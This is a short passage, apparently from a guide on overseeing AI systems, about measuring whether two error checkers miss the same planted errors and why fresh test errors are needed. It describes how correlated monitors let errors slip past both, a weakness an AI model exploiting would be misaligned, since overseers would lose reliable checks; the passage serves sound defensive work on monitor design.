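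- **Checkers that agree more often for no known reason.** Two checkers that each miss 20% of planted errors give the same verdict on 68% of them if their mistakes are independent. A rise to 88% would mean that they now share most of their misses, as in the earlier example where 14% of errors got past both. This could happen if a supplier quietly moved one checker to the same underlying model as the other.

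Each new test needs some errors that nobody has used before, because developers may have tuned the checkers to catch the old ones.
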